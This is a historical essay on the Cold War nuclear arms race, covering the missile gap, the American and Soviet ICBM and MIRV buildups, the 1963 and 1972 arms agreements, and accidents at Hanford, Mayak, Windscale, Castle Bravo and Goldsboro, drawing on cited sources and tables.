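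Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged these fears. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. But the Soviets had carried out only 25 long-range tests by that summer, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of missile experts had predicted. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace rather than as a crash effort, but still thought 400 to 500 missiles were possible by late 1962.

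The table compares the actual number of Soviet launchers with the forecasts that the agencies agreed on in early 1960 and with the Air Force's separate figures. The data come from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint.

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agreed forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
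| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on one forecast. For the middle of 1963, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the equivalent forecasts for mid-1961 as 200, 150 and 50. A large Soviet force would have helped the Air Force justify its own missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, but their interests may have helped them as much as their reasoning. British analysts forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that the assumptions mattered a great deal.

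The CIA's history says that the analysts would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. The analysts had no firm evidence that the Soviet Union was deploying missiles, but decided that it could still be doing so. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. But one CIA analyst, Roland Inlow, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers, along with many factories. Such an effort would have been hard to hide completely. The analysts gave too little weight to the lack of evidence for a large missile programme, whereas in the 1940s CIA analysts had dismissed good evidence of a large Soviet bomb programme.

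Senator John F. Kennedy began talking about a "missile gap" in August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower would not use the U-2 photographs to answer him because the flights were secret, but he arranged for officials to brief Kennedy in July 1960. Historians disagree about what Kennedy believed after that. Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt that there was a gap, but the claim sometimes made that he knew there was none goes too far. At the time of the election, his own government still forecast that the Soviet Union would have well over 100 missiles by the following summer.

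### Four missiles

U-2 flights might have settled sooner whether there was a missile gap. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defences shot down the pilot Gary Powers on his way to photograph suspected missile sites, including one at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. In August a satellite called Corona returned its first film, with more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced. The pictures were less sharp but covered much more ground.

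Kennedy took office in January 1961. His secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, examined the satellite photographs and told reporters in February that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. In the spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev's large missile force was a bluff. In June, American intelligence analysts still estimated 50 to 100 missiles. By September, after more satellite passes, they had reduced this to 10 to 25 launchers and expected few more in the months ahead, though the Air Force still dissented.

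Even that was too high. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, while the United States had about 40. The CIA later counted four as well for mid-1961.

The first Soviet ICBM was a good space rocket but a poor weapon. Its fuel had to stay so cold that crews could not leave it in the missile for long, and each launch site needed a lot of equipment. The CIA eventually concluded that the Soviet leaders had decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. Ellsberg concluded more broadly that the years from 1959 to 1962 had been their best opportunity to gain the ability to disarm the United States, and that they had not taken it.

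### The American buildup

Correcting the estimates did not stop the American buildup. After Sputnik the government had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for striking the Soviet Union. In March 1961, the month after McNamara's remarks to reporters, Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and double the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. Minuteman used solid fuel, so crews could launch it from its underground silo within minutes. The first one went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

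At the end of 1961, three months after the September estimate, the United States had 57 ICBMs. By the end of 1967 it had 1,054 (1,000 Minutemen and 54 larger Titans), as well as 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. The 57 ICBMs of 1961 were Atlas missiles, an older type that the Air Force had retired by 1965. The whole ICBM force of 1967 therefore entered service after the government knew there was no missile gap, though much of the development work and some of the orders came earlier.

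The evidence suggests that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen as a political compromise. Some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand, while White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. The journalist David Halberstam recounted a meeting at which Kennedy asked McNamara why he wanted 950 missiles if the advisers were right that 450 would do. McNamara supposedly answered that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. The story is second-hand, and its figure of 950 is slightly below the final 1,000.

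Official standards for deterrence do not explain the figure of 1,000 either. In 1964 McNamara said that weapons equivalent to 400 megatons would soon be enough to deter the Soviet Union. Schwartz notes that the American stockpile then had almost 17,000 megatons. The submarines alone carried nearly as many missiles as the 720 warheads Admiral Burke had thought sufficient in 1957. The country also kept bombers and land-based missiles, partly because neither the Air Force nor the Navy would let the other take sole responsibility for deterrence. The usual justification is that an enemy would find it hard to destroy all three kinds of force at once. James Schlesinger, a later secretary of defense, called this "just a rationalization".

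The case for building missiles was stronger than the case for building so many. Missiles in silos and submarines were much harder to destroy than bombers at an air base, and as they entered service the United States cut its bomber force from almost 1,400 in 1961 to about 560 in 1967. Planners also had to allow for missiles the Soviet Union had not yet built. But in 1967 President Lyndon Johnson, who had led hearings on the missile gap as a senator, told an audience that satellites had shown the earlier guesses to be far off and that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

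### The Soviet buildup

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States and partly make up for his shortage of ICBMs. American forces discovered the missiles in October and blockaded the island, after which he withdrew them. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, reportedly told an American negotiator afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

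The table gives Norris and Cochran's figures for the end of each year. Strategic warheads are those on ICBMs, submarine missiles and long-range bombers.

| Year | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 12 | 4 | 3,127 | 354 |
| 1961 | 57 | 10 | 3,153 | 423 |
| 1962 | 203 | 30 | 3,451 | 481 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 | 4,050 | 589 |
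| 1964 | 907 | 180 | 4,654 | 771 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 | 4,703 | 829 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 5,040 | 954 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 5,330 | 1,349 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 5,221 | 1,605 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 4,986 | 1,815 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 5,239 | 2,216 |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 6,340 | 2,441 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 7,873 | 2,573 |

The American missile buildup peaked about four years before the Soviet one. The United States added 394 ICBMs in 1963, its largest annual increase before the total levelled off, and the Soviet Union's largest increase was 368 in 1967. The Soviet Union was one launcher behind at the end of 1969 and more than 300 ahead a year later, but the United States still had more than twice as many strategic warheads.

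It is hard to say how much of this buildup was due to the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union was already deploying its second generation of missiles, and the growing American force would have given it a reason to respond anyway. The humiliation in Cuba probably made Soviet leaders more willing to pay for a large force. New missiles take years to design and install, so the jump in 1966 and 1967 is consistent with a decision made after the crisis.

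The new missiles were also better protected. In an updated count, Norris and Cochran (1997) found that 128 of the Soviet Union's 197 SS-7s, its main missile type in 1965, were at unprotected sites. By the end of 1972 the main type was the silo-based SS-11, which made up 990 of the country's 1,547 launchers.

American short-term forecasts had become much more accurate. A 1964 estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, put the number of Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in the middle of that year. Norris and Cochran's count for the end of the year is 180. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that after the missile gap, the CIA had systematically underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

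### Several warheads on one missile

The number of American warheads kept growing after the number of launchers levelled off. The United States was developing the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small guided platform. After the main rocket burns out, the platform adjusts its course between releases so that each warhead falls on a different target.

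The first Minuteman missiles with up to three warheads each went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine carrying Poseidon missiles, with up to ten warheads each, went to sea in March 1971. Between 1970 and 1975 the number of American strategic warheads almost doubled, from 5,239 to 10,090, while the number of bombers and missiles rose by only six.

One argument for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm the missile defence the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. But MIRVs also brought back the fear of a disarming first strike. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying its target. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 600 missiles and has none left, while its enemy still has about 400.

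With three warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two at every silo and use only 667 missiles. The chance that a silo survives both is:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

About 160 of the enemy's missiles survive, and the attacker has 333 in reserve, so striking first now leaves the attacker ahead. The example exaggerates the danger the real countries faced because it leaves out submarines, which an attacker would have had to find. But it shows why equal numbers of launchers could become less stable after each side improved its missiles.

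The Soviet Union began putting MIRVs on its ICBMs in 1975. Many of its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads, so the American advantage was always likely to be temporary. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully before the United States went ahead with MIRVs.

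### What slowed the race

The number of American ICBMs stopped growing in 1967, five years before any treaty limited it. By then the United States had a second-strike force that the Soviet Union had little hope of destroying. In the later Cold War, about 60% of American missile submarines were at sea at any time, compared with 15% to 20% of Soviet ones. The Soviet Union relied mainly on missiles in silos. According to *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, by 1972 either country could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. More missiles would have added little to that ability, though each government could still want more in order to threaten the other's weapons or to avoid looking weaker.

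Missile defence could have restarted the competition in launchers, because each country would have needed more missiles to get through the other's defences. It was also expensive, and an attacker could add warheads and decoys for less than the defender would spend to stop them. Both governments therefore had a financial reason to limit defences, and they did not have to give up much because neither had a system that could protect its whole country.

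The first important agreement concerned testing. Neither country tested nuclear weapons in 1959 or 1960, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the following month exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79. By Schwartz's count, tests in the 16 months to December 1962 accounted for 57% of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests ever conducted.

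In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Like the agreement on the hydrogen bomb that Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949, it needed no inspectors on the ground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed underground tests and did little to slow weapons development. In 1970 the United States began producing the warheads for its first MIRVs.

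Satellites then made it possible to limit missiles. The Baruch Plan had failed in 1946 partly because any inspection scheme that satisfied the United States would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors. By the late 1960s each country could count the other's silos and submarines from orbit. In the 1972 agreements, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its missiles from them.

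Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow that May. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers, including those under construction, for five years at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also limited missile submarines to 44 American and 62 Soviet vessels.

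Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped develop the theory of arms control, thought the main purpose of arms control was to make the relationship between the two countries more stable. According to James Cameron, a researcher at King's College London, the 1972 agreements fitted that idea well. Paul Nitze, by then one of the American negotiators, wanted the talks to go further and reverse the Soviet gains since the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon and Kissinger cared more about reaching an agreement before the 1972 election.

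### What the agreements left free

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers because the United States had more bombers and a long lead in MIRVs, neither of which the agreement limited. Both countries could also replace old missiles with more accurate ones. The agreement left warheads out partly because satellite photographs of a silo could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. The United States was also reluctant to give up a technology in which it was ahead.

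Both countries used this freedom. Between 1972 and 1980 the number of Soviet ICBMs fell from 1,547 to 1,398, but the number of warheads on them rose to about 5,000. In 1989 the Soviet Union had 11,320 strategic warheads, more than four times as many as in 1972, and the United States had 12,477. A second agreement on strategic weapons followed in 1979, but the United States never ratified it.

American fears about Soviet missiles also returned. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) says many Americans in the 1970s came to see the growing Soviet ICBM force as a threat to the strategic balance, although the United States still had more warheads overall and forces more likely to survive an attack. Some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but Norris and Cochran count 6,420 for 1985.

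## Accidents and safety margins under race pressure

Accidents are better evidence than budgets or warhead counts of how much danger the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in order to go faster. Competition did not cause all of them, however. Some happened because people did not yet understand the technology, because secrecy kept warnings from them, or because they were careless.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

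In the summer of 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists meeting in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide fast enough. If a bomb made the air hot enough for this to happen, the energy released might heat the neighbouring air and spread the reaction around the world.

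Oppenheimer took the possibility that a bomb would ignite the air seriously enough to cross the country to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that the two men thought only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe had made his own estimate and found ignition extremely unlikely. According to a 1991 interview with Bethe, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, this estimate soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, later did a much better calculation.

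Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. For each temperature, the three men worked out a "safety factor":

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

A fire could sustain itself only if the safety factor fell below 1. Even assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react and release as much energy as possible, the factor fell only to about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

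A factor of 1.6 would be uncomfortably small if a bomb could reach that temperature, and the three men called further work "highly desirable". In the early 1950s the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge to measure the reactions. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the three men had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data.

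The scientists differed in how sure they were, or at least in how they remembered it. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain before Trinity and worried only that a component he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire. According to Horgan, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of such a fire at slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives Compton's limit as three in a million. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Neither figure comes from the 1946 calculation, which compared heating with cooling and did not produce odds.

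Fear of Germany affected how the Americans handled the question. Compton and Oppenheimer decided to press ahead with the bomb while others assessed the danger. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and that scientists who wanted the bomb for their country might have been too easily reassured. He suggests a second team could have analysed the problem independently. A mistake would have left nobody to learn from it, which is also the worry about losing control of AI. But there is little sign that the race hurried the calculation itself, since three years passed between Teller's question and the test.

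The Germans seem to have had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer recalled that Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction would certainly remain under control. If ignition had been possible, American restraint alone would not have prevented it.

### Two deaths after the war

The first fatal accidents with bomb cores happened after Japan had agreed to surrender. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking heavy bricks by hand around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere, with only a guard present. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, bringing it closer to a chain reaction. His instruments showed that adding the last brick would start one. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped and fell onto the sphere, and the burst of radiation killed him within a month.

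Nine months later the same sphere killed Louis Slotin. On 21 May 1946 he was lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it, holding one edge up with a screwdriver, when the beryllium dropped. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) puts his radiation dose at about four times Daghlian's. Slotin died nine days later, and the accident also exposed seven other people in the room to radiation.

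*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints an account that Raemer Schreiber, one of the seven, wrote a week after the accident. Alvin Graves was going to take over some of Slotin's experiments and asked for a demonstration. Slotin said he would do one "in about two minutes" once Schreiber had finished some measurements. Schreiber replied that he would leave if it would take two minutes, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. He meant this mainly as a joke, because everyone trusted Slotin. Schreiber later defended Slotin by noting that nobody present had objected to the procedure.

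Malenfant judges the management more harshly and thinks familiarity had led to contempt for the hazard. After Daghlian's accident, the laboratory stopped people from doing hazardous experiments alone but let them keep assembling cores by hand. It suspended hand assembly only after Slotin's accident, until it could build remote-controlled equipment for the work.

Competition with another country does little to explain the accident. Wartime haste had probably encouraged the habit of working by hand, but the Soviet Union was still three years from a bomb. The core was at the laboratory that day because the Americans were preparing for tests in the Pacific, but those tests did not require a demonstration to be done in two minutes.

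### The plutonium plants

The American plant at Hanford exposed many more people to radiation. Dissolving uranium fuel to extract plutonium released radioactive iodine into the air. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so storing the fuel for a few months first removes most of the danger. During the war the plant waited much less time because Los Alamos needed plutonium. A government-funded reconstruction in the 1990s estimated that Hanford released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from late 1944 to the end of 1947, most of it in 1945. (A curie is roughly the radioactivity of one gram of radium.) People living nearby knew nothing about it. These releases are the best evidence that the first stage of the race also endangered people outside the programme.

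Longer storage then reduced the releases, but in December 1949 Hanford deliberately processed some fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, releasing roughly 8,000 curies of iodine. This release was clearly connected to the race, because it was meant to help the United States learn to detect Soviet plutonium plants, which it expected to use equally fresh fuel.

The Soviet counterpart was the Mayak plant in the southern Urals. Its first reactor started in June 1948 and the last of its five in September 1952, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*, a study of radiation exposure in the nearby city. The plant did not have enough storage for its radioactive waste, and waiting for more would have slowed production. From 1949 it put much of the waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from.

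*Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) puts the total discharged at about 10^17 becquerels, or 2.7 million curies. More than 30,000 people lived in the affected riverside villages between 1950 and 1961. Researchers have had to reconstruct how much radiation these residents received, which is difficult because the contamination is uneven and decreases downstream, as Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009) note in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*.

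Soviet scientists still had much to learn about the health effects of such waste, but the managers knew that it was radioactive. Secrecy kept the villagers from protecting themselves. Race pressure was probably the main cause of the discharges, and it continued after the first Soviet bomb test. The plant discharged most of the waste in 1950 and 1951, when the Soviet Union was trying to build a stockpile.

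Mayak also had the first known accident in which a chain reaction started by mistake inside a production plant. On 15 March 1953 two workers were moving plutonium solution between vessels. The plant had added a second row of vessels because the first could not hold all the solution. The rules limited each vessel to 500 grams of plutonium and required some to stay empty, but the staff were ignoring both. The log listed the receiving vessel as empty when it already contained plutonium. After the transfer the vessel held 842 grams, and the solution began to foam. The building had no alarm for such accidents, and nobody had trained the operators to prevent them.

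McLaughlin and colleagues, an American and Russian team, describe 22 accidents of this kind. The table counts them by period.

| Period | Soviet Union or Russia | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1945 to 1956 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1957 to 1965 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 1966 to 1999 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The cluster of accidents after 1957 coincided with the great expansion of warhead production. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the accidents to more material and larger plants without enough attention to safety, at a time when managers considered high output extremely important. At least two of the 15 accidents in that period involved reactor fuel rather than bomb material, so the arms race cannot explain all of them.

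The Soviet plants had used vessels of dangerous shapes because these allowed higher output. A narrow vessel lets more neutrons escape, so it can hold a solution that would start a chain reaction in a wide one. By 1968 the Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of the dangerous vessels. Managers in both countries also hired specialists and wrote better rules, and the accident rate fell to about a tenth of its peak. Both countries were still making bomb material, so safer production had been possible all along, though it would have been somewhat slower and more expensive.

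A tank of highly radioactive waste at Mayak exploded on 29 September 1957. Its cooling system had failed, so the waste heated up and dried out until its salts detonated. Shishkina and colleagues estimate that the explosion released 7.4 × 10^16 becquerels, or two million curies, into the atmosphere. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people away.

The arms race had produced the waste in the tanks, but the accident happened eight years after the first Soviet bomb, so the plant had had time to install reliable cooling and instruments. Neglect therefore seems at least as important a cause as haste. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, which kept other countries from learning from it.

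Schwartz found that the American government also put production ahead of everything else, and that secrecy makes it easier for officials to cut corners. He expected that cleaning up the American weapons plants would cost about as much as making the weapons had. Some of the apparent savings from going faster were costs the government had postponed.

### Windscale and the British hydrogen bomb

Less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak, a fire broke out in one of the two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, that made plutonium for British bombs. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946, and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, hoped that a British hydrogen bomb would persuade the Americans to start again. He also wanted to test one before an international agreement banned testing. These were the main reasons for Britain's hurry,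 and the Soviet Union was only an indirect one.

The hydrogen bomb programme needed tritium as well as plutonium. To make the tritium, staff loaded one of the reactors with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. The reactors' designers had also not allowed for the energy that builds up in graphite when neutrons knock its atoms out of place. The graphite can later release this energy suddenly as heat. Operators warmed the graphite from time to time to release the energy under control, but they had begun to do this less often.

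On 8 October 1957, operators at Windscale were heating a reactor's graphite to release its stored energy when the instruments seemed to show that it was cooling too soon, so they heated it again. The instruments were not in the hottest places. On 10 October the staff found uranium fuel burning. They tried carbon dioxide and then water, and the fire went out after they also shut off the air.

The release was first estimated at about 20,000 curies of iodine-131, and later estimates are roughly twice that. Both figures are far below Hanford's releases in 1945. The government banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Filters at the top of the chimney caught some of the radioactive particles. John Cockcroft, a senior physicist, had insisted on adding the filters during construction, and people at the site had called them his folly.

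William Penney, who ran the design of British nuclear weapons, led the inquiry. Although he was hardly independent of the programme, his committee blamed the second heating and the poor instruments, and found weaknesses in how the organisation shared responsibility for the reactors. Macmillan published only a shortened account because he feared the full report would harm his talks with the Americans. The government released the full report in 1988.

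Race pressure explains the lithium cartridges and some of the strain on a small staff, but the reactor's design was the result of ignorance. American secrecy had made that ignorance worse, because Hanford's engineers could not freely share their years of experience with graphite. The operators made an error of judgement, but they had no detailed instructions for the procedure and could not see what was happening inside the reactor.

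### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 was the clearest failure of calculation. Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, or 5 by Ord's account, but the bomb produced 15. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel would help the explosion by producing tritium, but assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. Fast neutrons also split lithium-7 and produce tritium. Ord reports that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

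The mistake was due to ignorance, though haste may have made it more serious. A new plant at Oak Ridge could not yet supply enough purified lithium-6, so more than half of the lithium in the bomb was the form the designers thought inactive. They could have waited for purer fuel or first measured the reaction they had overlooked.

Ord uses the 1954 Castle Bravo test to question the calculation about igniting the atmosphere. He argues that if the same laboratory could overlook an important reaction after years of work, nobody should have trusted its earlier answer so completely. This is a good argument against relying on a single group. But an equally large error in the earlier calculation would not have hidden a real danger of ignition, because nitrogen hardly fuses at the temperatures a bomb produces in air.

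The fallout was partly a separate failure. At the last weather briefing, forecasters reported that some of the winds were turning towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll to the east. The commanders went ahead without evacuating the atoll, though they had moved its people before much smaller tests in 1946. Radioactive ash fell on more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, and it took the Americans about two days to evacuate Rongelap. The ash also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said publicly that the boat must have been inside the danger zone, but it had been outside.

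A 6-megaton explosion would also have sent fallout towards Rongelap in those winds, though less of it, so the commanders share the blame with the physicists. They had left little margin for error in either the yield or the forecast. Less than four weeks later, after enlarging the danger zone, they exploded another lithium-fuelled bomb. Its yield was 11 megatons, also far above the original prediction.

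### A bomber over North Carolina

By 1961 the danger was no longer limited to plants and test sites, because armed bombers were flying through ordinary airspace. The Strategic Air Command kept some planes in the air with hydrogen bombs on board so that a missile attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. On the night of 23 to 24 January, one of these planes, a B-52, leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight men on board died. The plane was carrying two bombs with yields of nearly 4 megatons each.

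One bomb came down by parachute. As it fell, it went through most of the steps it would have followed in an attack, because its mechanisms responded to a crash as they would to a deliberate release. It did not explode because a switch the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe". The other bomb fell without a working parachute and broke apart in a muddy field. Investigators found its switch in the armed position, but the bomb had not completed other steps needed for it to explode.

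Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe and that bombs of this type were not safe enough for such flights. Engineers have since disagreed about how close the first bomb came to exploding. For it to explode, a short circuit would have had to reproduce the crew's signal at the right moment, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that was.

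A mechanical failure caused the crash, but the plane was carrying bombs because the United States feared Soviet missiles. The country had accepted the risk of flying them over its own territory in response to a missile gap that did not exist.

### How late the safety devices came

Crews kept the nuclear core of early American bombs apart from the explosives and inserted it only during the flight to a target, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. From 1957 the United States introduced weapons with the core sealed inside. These needed less maintenance and could be used immediately, which mattered more as warning times shrank. The pressure to react quickly made the weapons less safe in this respect.

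Designers then had to make sure that an accident could not set off a sealed weapon. The explosives around the core must detonate at many points at once to squeeze it evenly, whereas a fire or a crash would probably set them off at one point. The United States came to require that a detonation at any single point have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. In 1960 and 1961, during the pause in nuclear testing, Los Alamos secretly carried out very small experiments to check some weapons already in service whose safety was in doubt.

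This work appears to have succeeded. Bombers each carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Conventional explosives went off in both accidents and scattered plutonium, but neither accident produced a nuclear yield. The United States ended the airborne alert after the second crash, about seven years after Goldsboro.

Coded locks guarded against unauthorised use. The United States had been sending nuclear weapons to Europe since 1954, and in late 1960 members of Congress found some of them on allied aircraft with very few American guards. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, eight years after the first deployments. Locks were added to other weapons later, and missile submarines did not get a comparable system until the 1990s. Officers worried that a lock might stop them from firing in a war. They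 had some reason to worry about safety devices in general, since a mechanical one in the first Polaris warheads turned out to jam and might have caused a large share of them to fail.

Protection against the kind of electrical fault that Jones feared took longest. Sandia's engineers developed a barrier that would open only for a signal that a short circuit was extremely unlikely to produce. They paired it with a component designed to fail in a fire before the barrier did, which would disable the weapon. The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, 24 years after the American stockpile passed 1,000 warheads and ten years after it peaked at about 31,000. In 1990 only about half of the stockpile had the system.

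Part of that delay came from ignorance, because engineers had to learn from the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s how fires and crashes affected a weapon's circuits. But the government knew of the danger by 1974, when Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, warned it in writing about the older bombs on alert aircraft. Replacing them would have cost money and reduced the number of weapons ready for use, and many stayed on alert into the 1980s.

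No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, and a warhead of 1990 was much safer than one of 1960. But the total danger also depends on how many weapons there are and how they are handled. The American stockpile was about 1,400 times larger in 1960 than in 1947, so each warhead would have had to be that many times less likely to explode by accident to keep the overall risk the same. By 1960, many of the weapons were also on aircraft or missiles ready for launch. The wartime scientists had taken a risk on physics they had not fully tested. Later governments understood the weapons better, but they created many more opportunities for an accident.

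## When the nuclear race was most intense, and why

By most measures the nuclear race peaked at least eight years after the Trinity test, though the earliest and latest peaks are more than thirty years apart. In the table below, the figures for American warheads and explosive power up to 1961 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The 1967 figure comes from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The world total is an estimate from Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013).

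| Measure | Peak | Value at the peak | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in war | 1945 | Two bombs | The war with Japan |
| Percentage growth of the American stockpile | 1946 | 350% (from two bombs to nine) | A tiny starting number |
| Speed from major commitment to first explosion | 1942–45 and 1950–52 | 34 months and 33 months | Pace |
| Yearly American spending on bomb materials | 1953 | Almost the cost of the Manhattan Project | Resources |
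| American warheads built in a year | 1960 | 7,178 | Pace |
| Total American explosive power | 1960 | 20,491 megatons | Accumulation |
| Nuclear tests in a year | 1962 | 96 American, 79 Soviet | Pace, and a backlog |
| ICBMs added in a year | 1963 (US), 1967 (USSR) | 394 and 368 | Pace |
| American stockpile | 1967 | 31,255 warheads | Accumulation |
| World stockpile | 1986 | More than 70,000 warheads | Accumulation |
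| All American nuclear spending as a share of GDP | Unknown | Average above 1.2%, 1940–1996 | Resources |

### Effort and accumulation

A stockpile can keep growing after production slows, because it includes warheads built in earlier years. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, when it grew by only 80 warheads. The government built 1,693 warheads that year, less than a quarter of the number in 1960, and retired 1,649. (These figures do not add up exactly because the count of new warheads leaves out types still in service in 1993.) Norris (2013) estimated in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the United States built about 66,500 warheads in all, more than twice as many as it ever held at once.

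The world total peaked in 1986, even further from the years of greatest American effort. By then the American stockpile had shrunk to 23,317 warheads, and the world peak came from Soviet weapons. Explosive power is also an awkward measure. It fell by almost half in 1961 while the number of American warheads rose by 3,591, presumably because the military was replacing very large bombs with smaller warheads. Its largest yearly increase came in 1957, when it almost doubled.

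Two of the measures suggesting that the race peaked early are weaker evidence than they appear. The stockpile grew by a larger percentage in 1946 than in any later year, but the increase was only seven bombs, and Los Alamos was losing its scientists at the time. The use of the bomb in 1945 shows how far the United States would go against an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but not how hard anyone was competing to build them.

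Speed is a better argument that the race was most intense during the war. Later programmes probably never moved faster than the wartime one. The hydrogen bomb took about as long to develop as the atomic bomb, even though its designers inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants.

In 1953, the US government committed nearly twice as much money to bomb materials as the Manhattan Project spent in 1944, its year of highest spending. The economy had grown by much less over the same period. The comparison somewhat overstates spending in 1953, because the government paid out the money over several years.

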